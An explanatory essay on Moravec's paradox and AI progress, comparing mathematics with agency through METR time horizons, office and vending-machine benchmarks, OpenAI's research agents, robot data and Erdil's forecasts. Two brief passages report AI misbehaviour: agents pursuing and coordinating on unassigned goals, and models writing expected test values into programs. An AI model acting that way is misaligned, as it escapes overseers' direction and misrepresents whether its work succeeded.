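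The same problem arose with an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original test had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours. The model succeeded on about 60 per cent of those that took one to two hours and none that took two to four. The fitted curve put the model's horizon at 59 minutes, so it wrongly predicted that the model would fail most of the one-to-two-hour tasks.

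The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter 50 per cent horizon when its results improve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the whole curve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The horizons are also uncertain because they depend on uncertain human times. METR's analysis suggests that one person's time on a task is usually within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by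 less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis, so the rate of progress is better established than the horizons themselves.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR's published horizons may be too low as a measure of agency. People, like models, fail more often as tasks get longer, so a model that completes half of 20-hour tasks might be doing as well as a person. METR has given its records of human failure little weight because the people it hired had weak incentives to finish long tasks. That seems a good reason to be cautious about those records, but a model shouldn't have to be more reliable than skilled people are.

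METR's revised test, published on 20 November 2026 and described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and some that cannot be scored automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker when a task requires judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

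### Office workflows and a vending machine

Unlike most jobs, METR's main tests give models clear instructions and a clear standard of success. Desktop work is usually more complicated. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) consists of 108 professional workflows in which a model must operate ordinary programs through their windows and buttons. To produce a finished piece of work, it must carry information between applications and take account of earlier records and of changes along the way. The median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours.

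The highest rate of full completion in June 2026 was 20.6 per cent. The curve for Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, predicts that the model would complete about 77 per cent of the METR tasks that take a person 1.6 hours. The comparison is rough, since the models and tools differ, but a gap this large suggests that length is only part of the difficulty. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the kinds of failure found on OSWorld 2.0, where models face demands similar to those on Kirsh's tea-maker. Models lose track of constraints or of information they will need later, miss parts of the computer's state that aren't visible on the screen, and fail to check their work.

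Later scores on OSWorld 2.0 can look far higher because many of them give partial credit. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports both a binary score, which counts a workflow only if the model gets everything right, and a partial score, which averages how much of each workflow the model completed. A model that meets nine out of ten equally weighted requirements in every workflow would get a partial score of 90 per cent and a binary score of zero. The harness also lets a model type commands directly, whereas most of the official entries had to use windows and buttons, so its results can't show how far agents have progressed since June.

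An assistant that runs a business has to stay on course for much longer. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, tested how well models could manage a simulated vending machine. Each task, such as ordering stock, setting prices or paying a daily fee, was easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Models sometimes misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then got sidetracked and rarely recovered.

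The breakdowns had no clear connection with when a model ran out of room for its past messages, which gives some support to Erdil's view that poor memory doesn't explain all such failures. Models have since improved. In a later version of the test, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so the model stayed solvent but was still far from running the business well.

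METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI agents found that they had pursued and coordinated on goals nobody assigned, which shows persistence but not sound judgement.

### Agents in real research

AI companies now use their own models to do research, which provides evidence from tasks that no test designer chose. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

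OpenAI published new figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The first two rows below give the shares of tasks that agents completed without human help, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. METR's formula can be used to estimate time horizons from these shares, assuming that typical tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

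| Real research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours, completed unaided | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours, completed unaided | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last row is the least certain because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also put OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon at 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and Google's at about 9 minutes. If these figures are roughly right, agents now finish many more long tasks than they did in the spring, but the length of task people can confidently hand over has hardly changed.

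Some of the improvement may not be real. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports. The success rate would rise if researchers learned what agents do well and gave them more of it, but would fall if they came to trust agents with harder work.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25 per cent of those to write code for inference systems, the software that runs a finished model. A simple version of the evolutionary argument implies the opposite order, because watching events and deciding when something needs attention sounds a lot like what animals do, while writing this kind of code sounds more like abstract reasoning. But monitoring may consist mostly of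 comparing a few graphs with their usual shapes, while a change to a large system can break parts the programmer has never seen.

OpenAI's researchers complained most about agents' judgement. Some said agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that people must check closely before building on it. Those who worked on GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with all the central ideas. Some said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said their main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

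Anthropic's experience appears similar, but outsiders can check less of it. METR studied the company's research for 11 weeks and found that its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly to people using it as a research assistant, and saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. However, METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

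AI agents can have the technical skill to finish a research project without producing results that experts accept. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports two case studies in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question.

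### How far agency lags

Mathematics and office work have no common unit of difficulty, but we can compare how quickly the odds of success rose in each. Between March and September 2026, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 38 to 97.6 per cent, a roughly 65-fold increase in the odds of success. Between March and October, the odds that OpenAI's agents would complete a two-to-four-hour task unaided roughly tripled.

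The figure for mathematics is imprecise, because one more failure would have lowered Astra's score to 39 out of 41 and halved its odds of success. Corrections to the problems may also account for some of the rise. If 42 per cent of the original problems were impossible to get right, GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved about 66 per cent of the rest. After allowing for both, the odds still rose about tenfold, compared with threefold for research tasks. Erdil was therefore right that mathematics was improving faster, although agency improved much more than he had seen by early 2025.

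In October 2026, OpenAI's agents had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2.2 hours on real research tasks. Models had passed that length between February and August 2025 on METR's tests, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so performance on real tasks lagged 14 to 20 months behind.

This estimate could be much too high, because METR times people who are new to the code they are working on. Naam reports that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's task lengths describe such experts, 2.2 hours of their work could equal up to 22 hours on METR's scale, and the lag at 50 per cent success would disappear. At 80 per cent success, even a tenfold adjustment turns 16 minutes into 2 hours 40 minutes, which is still less than the 4 hours that Naam says Claude Mythos Preview had reached on METR's tests early in the year. So the evidence for a lag is much stronger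 when the models must work reliably.

The gap doesn't appear to be closing. The implied horizon for real research at 50 per cent success doubled about every five months between March and October, close to the pace on METR's tests. At 80 per cent success it barely changed, and Naam finds a growing gap between real work and projections from the tests. FrontierMath scores are now so close to the maximum that they have little room to rise, so a smaller difference between the two percentages would not by itself show that agency was catching up.

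Models improved extremely fast at METR's software tasks, which require them to act, watch the results and change course. This complicates a simple division between reasoning and agency. Progress has been slowest where nobody can state in advance exactly what a good result looks like, whether the task is designing an experiment, judging a philosophical argument or running an office.

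## Whether evolution or training data explains the pattern

Mathematics and office work are both very recent by evolutionary standards, so their ages can't explain why models improved so much faster at mathematics. Training might explain it, because the internet holds a great deal of worked mathematics but few records of anyone running an office, and a computer can check a mathematical answer more easily than a manager's decision. If data and feedback also explain why robot hands lag behind chatbots, knowing how old an ability is may not improve forecasts of AI progress.

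### A fair sample of tasks

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that there is a pattern to explain. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the two measures against each other. Instead, researchers generalise from the tasks that interest them.

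Judging how bright an image is and playing noughts and crosses are easy for both people and machines, and programmers solve thousands of such problems without attracting attention. Predicting hit songs or stock prices is hard for both, so there is little progress to discuss. Researchers study football, which is easy for people and hard for robots, because it is a good test of progress. They also work on web search, which is hard for people and easy for machines, because it is useful.

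Suppose 100 tasks divide evenly among these four combinations. Then a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. But a researcher who overlooks the 25 tasks that are easy for both and the 25 that are hard for both will see only the other 50, in which every task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, a forum post, makes nearly the same objection but separates the popular slogan, that people and computers have opposite strengths in general, from what Moravec probably meant. Moravec's narrower claim contrasted reasoning with perception and movement. Narayanan's point about sampling undermines the slogan, but the narrower contrast could still be real.

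According to a reply to the post, difficulty may not have a single scale. People may occupy only a narrow part of the possible range in each ability. Manipulating 3 symbols in your head is easy and manipulating 30 is very hard, but the difference is trivial for a computer. Machines would then be far below or far above the human range for most of their history, so the contrast between abilities would look extreme at almost any date.

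Few researchers have tried to measure difficulty for both people and machines. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (2023) found that earlier studies had no consistent way to do so, and proposed an experiment. The broadest evidence since then comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They gave 41 language models written examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and asked people with experience of each job to rate the results. The models' work was good enough to use without edits 60 per cent of the time.

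Models did slightly worse on longer tasks, whereas the slogan implies that they should do better, if time is a fair measure of how hard a task is for people. A tenfold increase in the time a person needs divided the odds of success by about 1.3, enough to lower a 60 per cent success rate to 53. In roughly half of the groups of occupations that Mertens and colleagues examined, there was no clear relationship between task length and success. In METR's software tests, a tenfold increase divides Claude Opus 4.6's odds by about 4.

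This result is closer to "unrelated" than to "opposite", as the forum post expected. But the study can't test Moravec's narrower claim, because it left out purely physical work. It also used GPT-4 to remove tasks where a language model seemed unlikely to save time, which would hide part of any relationship. The models did best on written tasks from installation, maintenance and repair, at 69 per cent, and worst on legal ones, at just under 50 per cent. Repairers' paperwork seems easy for AI, so any protection they have from automation must come from the work the study excluded.

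*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) included physical work but didn't measure performance. Three language models rated about 19,000 tasks on how much people vary at them (a proxy for evolutionary history), how much training data exists, how much they depend on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has better algorithms for them. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least.

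Those results match Erdil's predictions, but they do little to confirm his theory because Schaal built the index from it. Schaal's comparison with an earlier index, which estimated how much language models could speed up each job, is more informative. After allowing for eight other measures, the ratings for data rose about four times as steeply with that index as the ratings for variation did. This hints that data matter more than age, though all these numbers are estimates of what AI could do. Narayanan is right that the full test is missing.

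### Closed and open problems

Narayanan also disputes that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec praised programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks in a required order. These programs did well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules define the whole problem, but failed in the real world. According to Narayanan, IBM's Watson later excelled in narrow demonstrations but disappointed in practical use. Reasoning about law or scientific research requires common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for AI, so they can't consistently say that reasoning in general is easy.

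Narayanan also suspects that abstract reasoning isn't a separate skill. Moravec thought it depended on much older knowledge of the physical world, and Narayanan suggests that perhaps nothing can learn to reason without that knowledge. If so, it makes little sense to compare the difficulty of reasoning with that of the older abilities, because anyone who builds a system that can reason must also build those abilities.

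AI has scored nearly perfectly on FrontierMath's hardest tier but has had answers to unpublished research questions rejected, which fits the distinction between closed and open problems. But AI is getting better at open problems, as the recent gains of OpenAI's research agents show. Language models are also evidence against the idea that reasoning needs a body, although they learned from text written by people with bodies.

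The best reply to Narayanan's essay is an argument Erdil made a year earlier. Erdil accepted that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly related to how hard it is for AI, but he attributed this to natural selection, which improved some abilities much more than others. Otherwise, he thought, the same tasks would tend to be hard for both, because brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways.

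Erdil always considered training data as well as evolutionary age. He expected early automation of tasks where natural selection had done little to improve human ability and where a machine could train on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. High-level management met the first condition, but he warned that a shortage of data would be a particularly severe obstacle. His version survives most of Narayanan's criticisms but is harder to test, because if AI masters an old ability early or a recent one late, he can attribute the result to data. He considers the comparison with brains most useful for tasks that AI can't yet do, because those have no trend to extrapolate.

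### Few records of action

Physical Intelligence describes Moravec's paradox as a problem of sparse data. People don't post instructions online for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because readers already know how and the people posting couldn't put the movements into words. A model trained on the internet therefore learns what a clean pan is without learning the movements needed to clean one.

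Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. Robots need video paired with the motor commands that produced each movement, and the largest such dataset held about one year's worth. If developers collected one year's worth each year, they would need 100,000 years to match the data behind ChatGPT.

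The reading time is easy to check. A typical training set in 2024 had about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading it takes

10<sup>13</sup> × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> minutes,

or about 57,000 years without a break. Images and larger training sets could easily bring the total to 100,000.

Goldberg considered simulation and online video as other sources of robot data. Simulation works for walking but is unreliable for handling objects, and exact finger movements are extremely difficult to recover from the flat images in YouTube's 35,000 years of video. He therefore recommends using conventional engineering to get robots doing narrow jobs, where they can collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. Those data come from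 real robots, but they are too repetitive to provide the variety a general-purpose robot needs.

The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that collection will stay slow. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data, says it collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data in 2025, or about 11 years of continuous recording. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 9,000 years, but it would take about 13 years if the amount collected doubled every year.

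Robots may also need much less than 100,000 years of data, because developers can start with a model already trained on text and images. Physical Intelligence's robots, for example, learned most of Holson's challenges from a few hours of new data each. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that larger robot models begin to learn from videos of people. If other laboratories confirm this, online video will be more useful than Goldberg expected.

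### What a child sees

LeCun uses a different comparison to argue that text is a poor source of knowledge about the world. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. The child has therefore taken in

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 10<sup>15</sup> bytes.

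LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of visual data. That is about 50 times as much as a language model gets from 10<sup>13</sup> training tokens of two bytes each, which total 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. He concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing the world and interacting with it.

His later figures no longer show the gap. In the 2026 talk that The Next Web reported, he put both the internet's text and the child's visual input at about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which implies that the child takes in 2 megabytes a second instead of 20. He now has to rely on the content of the data rather than the amount, and he does say that video, though repetitive, is full of information about how objects behave.

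Other estimates of the rate differ far more, because the visual system discards most of what reaches the eye. *The restless brain* gives 10<sup>10</sup> bits a second for the light falling on the retina, 10<sup>6</sup> for the signals leaving it, and only 10<sup>4</sup> for those that reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that people use only about 10 bits a second in anything they do, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube. Over LeCun's 16,000 hours, these rates give very different totals:

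| Where the information is counted | Bits a second | Bytes by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10<sup>10</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Optic nerve, on LeCun's 2024 estimate | 1.6 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Signals leaving the retina | 10<sup>6</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Signals reaching the visual cortex | 10<sup>4</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Information used in behaviour | 10 | 7 × 10<sup>7</sup> |

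LeCun's 2024 figure for a language model's training text, 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, falls in the middle of the table. A child's visual input ranges from hundreds of times less than this to thousands of times more, depending on where you measure it.

Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that language is already compressed, so a model may learn more from a byte of it than from a byte of video. LeCun answered that language only approximately describes what people perceive and think, and that intelligence has to be grounded in some reality, even a simulated one. *Training on massive amounts of text offsets lack of exposure* illustrates Fridman's point with a model that has never seen a sunrise but can describe one persuasively because it was trained on so much text about sunrises. Text is less able to make up for missing experience with things people seldom write about, such as greasy pans.

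A more serious problem is that LeCun's comparison leaves out blind people, as a commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out. Someone blind from birth receives none of the 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of visual data he counts, yet still learns to talk, make plans and run a household. Agency therefore can't depend on a huge quantity of visual data. It might still depend on touch, or on acting and finding out what happens, which blind children do as much as anyone. The commenter adds that current models also train on images, which LeCun didn't count in their data.

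LeCun's measure also conflicts with Goldberg's. If a robot's cameras recorded 20 megabytes a second for a year, they would collect about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which is 30 times LeCun's figure for text. Robots would then already have more data than chatbots in bytes, but only a hundred-thousandth as much in years. Neither unit measures how much the data teach a machine about what to do next, since an hour of video of a blank wall contains many bytes but teaches very little. The estimates show that records of action are a different and scarcer kind of data, but they aren't enough to predict how long robots will take to catch up.

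### Work that a computer can mark

Models can go beyond their training examples if they get feedback on whether they succeeded. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, described the method in a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Developers give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, for instance by comparing a final number with the correct one or by running a program's tests. Reinforcement learning then rewards the attempts that pass. Developers previously relied on people to choose the better of two answers, but people are poor judges and tend to favour longer answers.

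At the time, Douglas thought that only mathematics and competitive programming offered conclusive evidence that this method could produce expert performance. He said models did well at a task if developers could give them a good feedback loop for it, and struggled with vaguer tasks that required a lot of discovery. He expected AI to do work worthy of a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-winning novel, because science has more verifiable steps.

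Slow feedback is nearly as bad for training as no feedback. Suppose a model needs a million attempts to learn a skill and can make 1,000 at a time. If checking each attempt takes a minute, training takes about 17 hours. If the attempts are business decisions and each takes three months to prove good or bad, training takes 250 years. A simulated company would be faster, but its usefulness would depend on how realistic its simulated customers and staff were.

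Automatic checking has limits even in programming. Douglas noted that models sometimes work out what a test checks and write the expected values into the program. Reinforcement learning also depends on what a model has already learned from text, so feedback works best where data are already plentiful.

Narayanan offers the same explanation for the limits of legal reasoning. A chess program can play millions of games and get an immediate result for each, but there is no equally fast and accurate way to grade millions of legal arguments. He adds that AI may also be limited by what nobody yet knows, as in medicine. Both limits also apply to people, and neither depends on how the brain evolved.

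### Five abilities compared

The evolutionary account and the training account (data and feedback together) both predict that mathematics will be easy for AI and dexterity will be hard. Their predictions differ for evolutionarily old abilities with plentiful data or feedback, and for evolutionarily recent abilities with little of either.

| | Data or feedback plentiful | Data and feedback scarce |
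|---|---|---|
| **Old ability** | Image recognition: very good since the 2010s. Walking: useful on rough ground since about 2020 | Dexterity: still unreliable |
| **Recent ability** | Mathematics: research-level problems solved by 2026 | Management and open-ended research: still need human direction |

Image recognition was once a standard example of Moravec's paradox. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but took until the 2010s to match people at picking out the objects in a photograph. The breakthrough came in 2012 in a contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. AlexNet, a neural network trained on 1.2 million of the photographs, missed about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the next-best program. By 2015 the best network made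 fewer errors than a trained person who took the same test.

Narayanan notes that researchers had largely worked out the ideas behind these networks in the 1980s, before Moravec published *Mind Children*. They lacked the graphics chips to train them and the photographs that ImageNet later supplied. This strongly favours the training account, because sight is as old as any ability in the table. It also shows how suddenly a "hard" ability can become easy, which is why Narayanan thinks the paradox gives people false comfort about robots.

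But networks that could name what was in a photograph still couldn't judge whether a stack of plates was about to fall. Computers could also do arithmetic about 60 years before they could recognize objects in photographs. The evolutionary account correctly predicts that order, but it is wrong if it implies that object recognition required a new design.

Walking also favours the training account, since simulators supply both the practice and the feedback. But before fast simulators existed, few people would have said feedback on walking was plentiful. If we wait until machines have mastered an ability to decide whether it had enough feedback, the account can never be proved wrong. We can use it to make predictions only if we measure the supply of data and feedback beforehand.

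Dexterity fits both accounts, since hands evolved long ago, records of what they do are scarce, and simulators model physical contact poorly. Mathematics also fits both, but the data account is hard to reconcile with the logic program of 1956, which succeeded with no training data. Narayanan's distinction explains this better, because in a closed domain the rules determine which steps are allowed and whether the program has finished.

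The simple evolutionary account fails most clearly on management and open-ended research. Neither ability existed 100 million years ago, so under that account both should have been among the easier ones for AI. Erdil could reply that managing people draws on older social skills, such as judging who will cooperate, but this is less convincing for research. Slow and unclear feedback better explains why models lag in research.

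So in both cells where the accounts disagree, the evidence favours the training-data account. But that evidence comes from a handful of well-known cases, the kind of sample Narayanan warns against.

### What evolution supplies in place of data

The evolutionary and training-data accounts are compatible if animals inherit some of what machines have to get from data. Language models train on far more words than children hear. According to Frank (2023), a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words. GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens, roughly 8,000 times as many, and one later model on 3.6 trillion, or 60,000 times as many. A child can also see things and talk with people who answer her, so inheritance needn't explain the whole difference. But if inheritance explains much of it, language was never easy for machines in the sense of needing little experience, and their success depended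 on engineers having an enormous supply of text.

Evolutionary history would then affect how much data a machine needs, and the internet would determine whether engineers can get it. They could get enough photographs and text that it hardly mattered how long ago vision and language evolved. They can't yet get enough recordings of touch, so a robot has to learn from scarce data what an animal partly inherits. Animals may mostly inherit a good way of learning, because the genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections.

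An ability's evolutionary age may also be one reason training data for it is scarce. Minsky thought people are least aware of what their minds do best. If he was right, and if people do best what evolved earliest, then old abilities would tend to leave few written records. They would look hard for AI even if data were the only thing that mattered. A simple correlation between age and difficulty therefore can't show that these abilities were hard for natural selection to produce.

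Researchers can separate the two influences by giving a general-purpose learning method the same experience as a child. If it learns as well as the child, the child's evolved advantages weren't necessary for that learning. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) applied this approach to ordinary image networks, using video from a child's viewpoint, and reports that they developed powerful visual abilities without much built-in structure. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, Orhan and Wang (2024) trained a network on recordings from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 31 months. The network could then learn to recognise types of action from a few labelled examples.

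These results suggest that a general method can learn a good deal of basic vision from a child's experience, as the training account predicts. They don't show that it can learn all of basic vision, partly because there is so little footage. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses BabyView, the largest collection of its kind, which has 863 hours of video from 31 children. That is about 5 per cent of the time LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. The cameras also didn't record what the children were trying to do or how they moved their muscles, and a similar test of dexterity or agency would need both.

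## What the argument implies for forecasts, and how such forecasts have done

A forecaster has to estimate when AI will acquire an ability, whether that ability is hard for AI because of its age or because of a lack of data. Erdil has made one of the most detailed estimates. In April 2025 he estimated that AI would take about 20 years to automate all remote work, with a 30 per cent chance that it would do so within ten. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI might surpass almost everyone at almost everything in two or three years. Some economists, including William Nordhaus, thought it might take more than a century.

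### Erdil's 20 years

No test measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so Erdil started by estimating roughly how much yearly revenue he would expect from AI that did all of it. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, which suggests a worldwide figure of $30 trillion. He reduced this to $20 trillion because such jobs account for a smaller share of wages in other countries.

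Buyers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, and reaching $20 trillion would take between seven and eight doublings. At one doubling a year, AI would reach full automation in seven to eight years. But Erdil expected growth to slow, as it had for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it doubled at most twice more in the following 25 years. For AI, he preferred a curve in which the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.4 years, the seventh takes 8.5, and all seven together take 26.

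Moravec's paradox affects forecasts through the amount of computing each task requires. Erdil estimated how much faster computers are than people at different tasks. By his estimates, one machine could do the arithmetic of a million people, but it would take 1,000 machines to match a million translators and more than 100,000 to match a million web researchers. If this advantage keeps shrinking as more tasks are automated, as he expected, automating the last ones will require at least as much computing as the brains of the people who now do them.

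This gave him a second way to estimate the date. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per brain, all human brains together perform about 10<sup>25</sup>. If the price of computing keeps falling at its recent rate, a dollar will buy 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in 20 years. A world that spent $10 trillion a year on data centres would then have

3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per dollar × 10<sup>13</sup> dollars a year ÷ (3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds a year) = 10<sup>26</sup> operations a second,

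or about ten times as much as all human brains. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, equivalent to only 4 million brains.

The comparison sets a high requirement, because it includes people who are asleep and people whose work isn't remote. If a billion people do remote work for 40 hours a week, their working hours account for about a thirtieth of the computing in all human brains. Erdil's figures imply that the world's supply of computing will double about every 16 months, so a requirement 30 times smaller would bring the date forward by nearly seven years. The estimate of a single brain's computing is also uncertain by a factor of ten in each direction, which could move the date by another four or five years either way.

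Erdil also had evidence that AI was not using computing power much more productively than people do. In early 2025 the AI industry earned roughly $10,000 a year per H100, an Nvidia chip with about the processing power he attributes to a brain. That was close to the world's average economic output per person, and revenue per chip had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT's release despite large improvements in the models. Revenue is an imperfect measure of productivity, though, since companies also use chips for training and may charge much less than the work is worth.

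### When there is no trend to extrapolate

Erdil's estimate varied. In the conversation with Barnett, recorded at about the same time, he gave roughly 30 years for AI that could do any job that can in principle be done remotely. He had said 40 years in November 2023. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he gave 2045 as the date for AI that could do "literally everything" a remote worker does.

He saw no clear trend in agency and told Barnett that he therefore fell back on an "evolutionary prior". He estimated how much useful computing evolution might have done, spread his probability over the amounts of computing engineers might need, and ruled out the amounts they had already tried.

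This calculation is a simplification, not Erdil's own. Suppose the computing needed to train a capable agent is equally likely to fall in any tenfold interval between 10<sup>27</sup> operations and 10<sup>41</sup>, the evolution anchor in Cotra's report. If developers reach 10<sup>30</sup> by 2030, they will have covered three of the 14 intervals, so the chance of success by then is 3 in 14, or 21 per cent. Erdil's own figure for matching the human brain by the end of the decade was 20 to 25 per cent if computing is the main thing that matters, and perhaps 15 per cent overall. After 2030 developers won't be able to increase their spending as quickly, so each further interval will take longer to cover, and the median date can be decades away even if the chance of early success is fairly high.

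The answer depends heavily on the upper limit. If the limit is 10<sup>34</sup>, three intervals out of seven give a 43 per cent chance by 2030. An upper limit of 10<sup>41</sup> seems too cautious for software agents, because engineers achieved fluent language and useful image recognition with far less computing than the evolution anchor.

Erdil also suggested a solution that needs much less computing. He thought it more than 80 per cent likely that a trillion tokens of records of models making and following plans could easily be enough to overcome the problem with agency. Nobody had such records, and he didn't know what they would cost to produce. But if he was right, the main obstacle is data, and the amount of computing evolution did is a poor guide to when AI will overcome the problem. He, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu later worked on that obstacle at their company, Mechanize. The Decoder's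 *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes the simulated workplaces the company builds, with software development as the first target.

### Counting the abilities that remain

Barnett expected AI with the necessary abilities in about 10 to 15 years. He reasoned that AI had mastered games such as Go and StarCraft in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the middle of the decade. If only three or four such major areas remained, and AI continued to master one every few years, it would master the last of them by 2040.

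Erdil replied that training computation had grown by about nine orders of magnitude during that period, or three for each ability gained. He expected little more than three further orders by 2030, enough for perhaps one more ability. He also doubted that anyone could count the abilities AI still lacked, because people in 2010 could have said that only one or two remained. He argued that each time AI masters one ability, people notice others that they had taken for granted. He expected another advance as large as the one in mathematics before 2030, but guessed that it would not be in agency.

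Patel used the evolutionary argument to reach the opposite forecast. He pointed out that no animal can book a flight or do remote work, and he thought people differ from other animals in their ability to form a long-term plan and carry it out in an unfamiliar place. He reasoned that this ability evolved recently, so AI should acquire it soon. Erdil answered that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that humans mainly gained language and culture, which let them learn from much better data. He thought AI with the abilities of animals might already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

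They disagree about the agency premise. The argument supports a late date for software agents if planning a project relies mostly on abilities people share with lions, and an early date if it relies mostly on abilities that lions lack.

### If AI research comes first

In December 2024 Erdil listed the tasks he expected AI to automate early, including software engineering and the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science. He specifically mentioned AI research. This is a problem for anyone who uses the evolutionary argument to support a long timeline, because if AI can do AI research early, it might then help engineers solve everything else.

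The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds its forecasts around this possibility. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI automating first programming and then AI research. The group forecasts when three kinds of AI will arrive:

- An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers with no AI.
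- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

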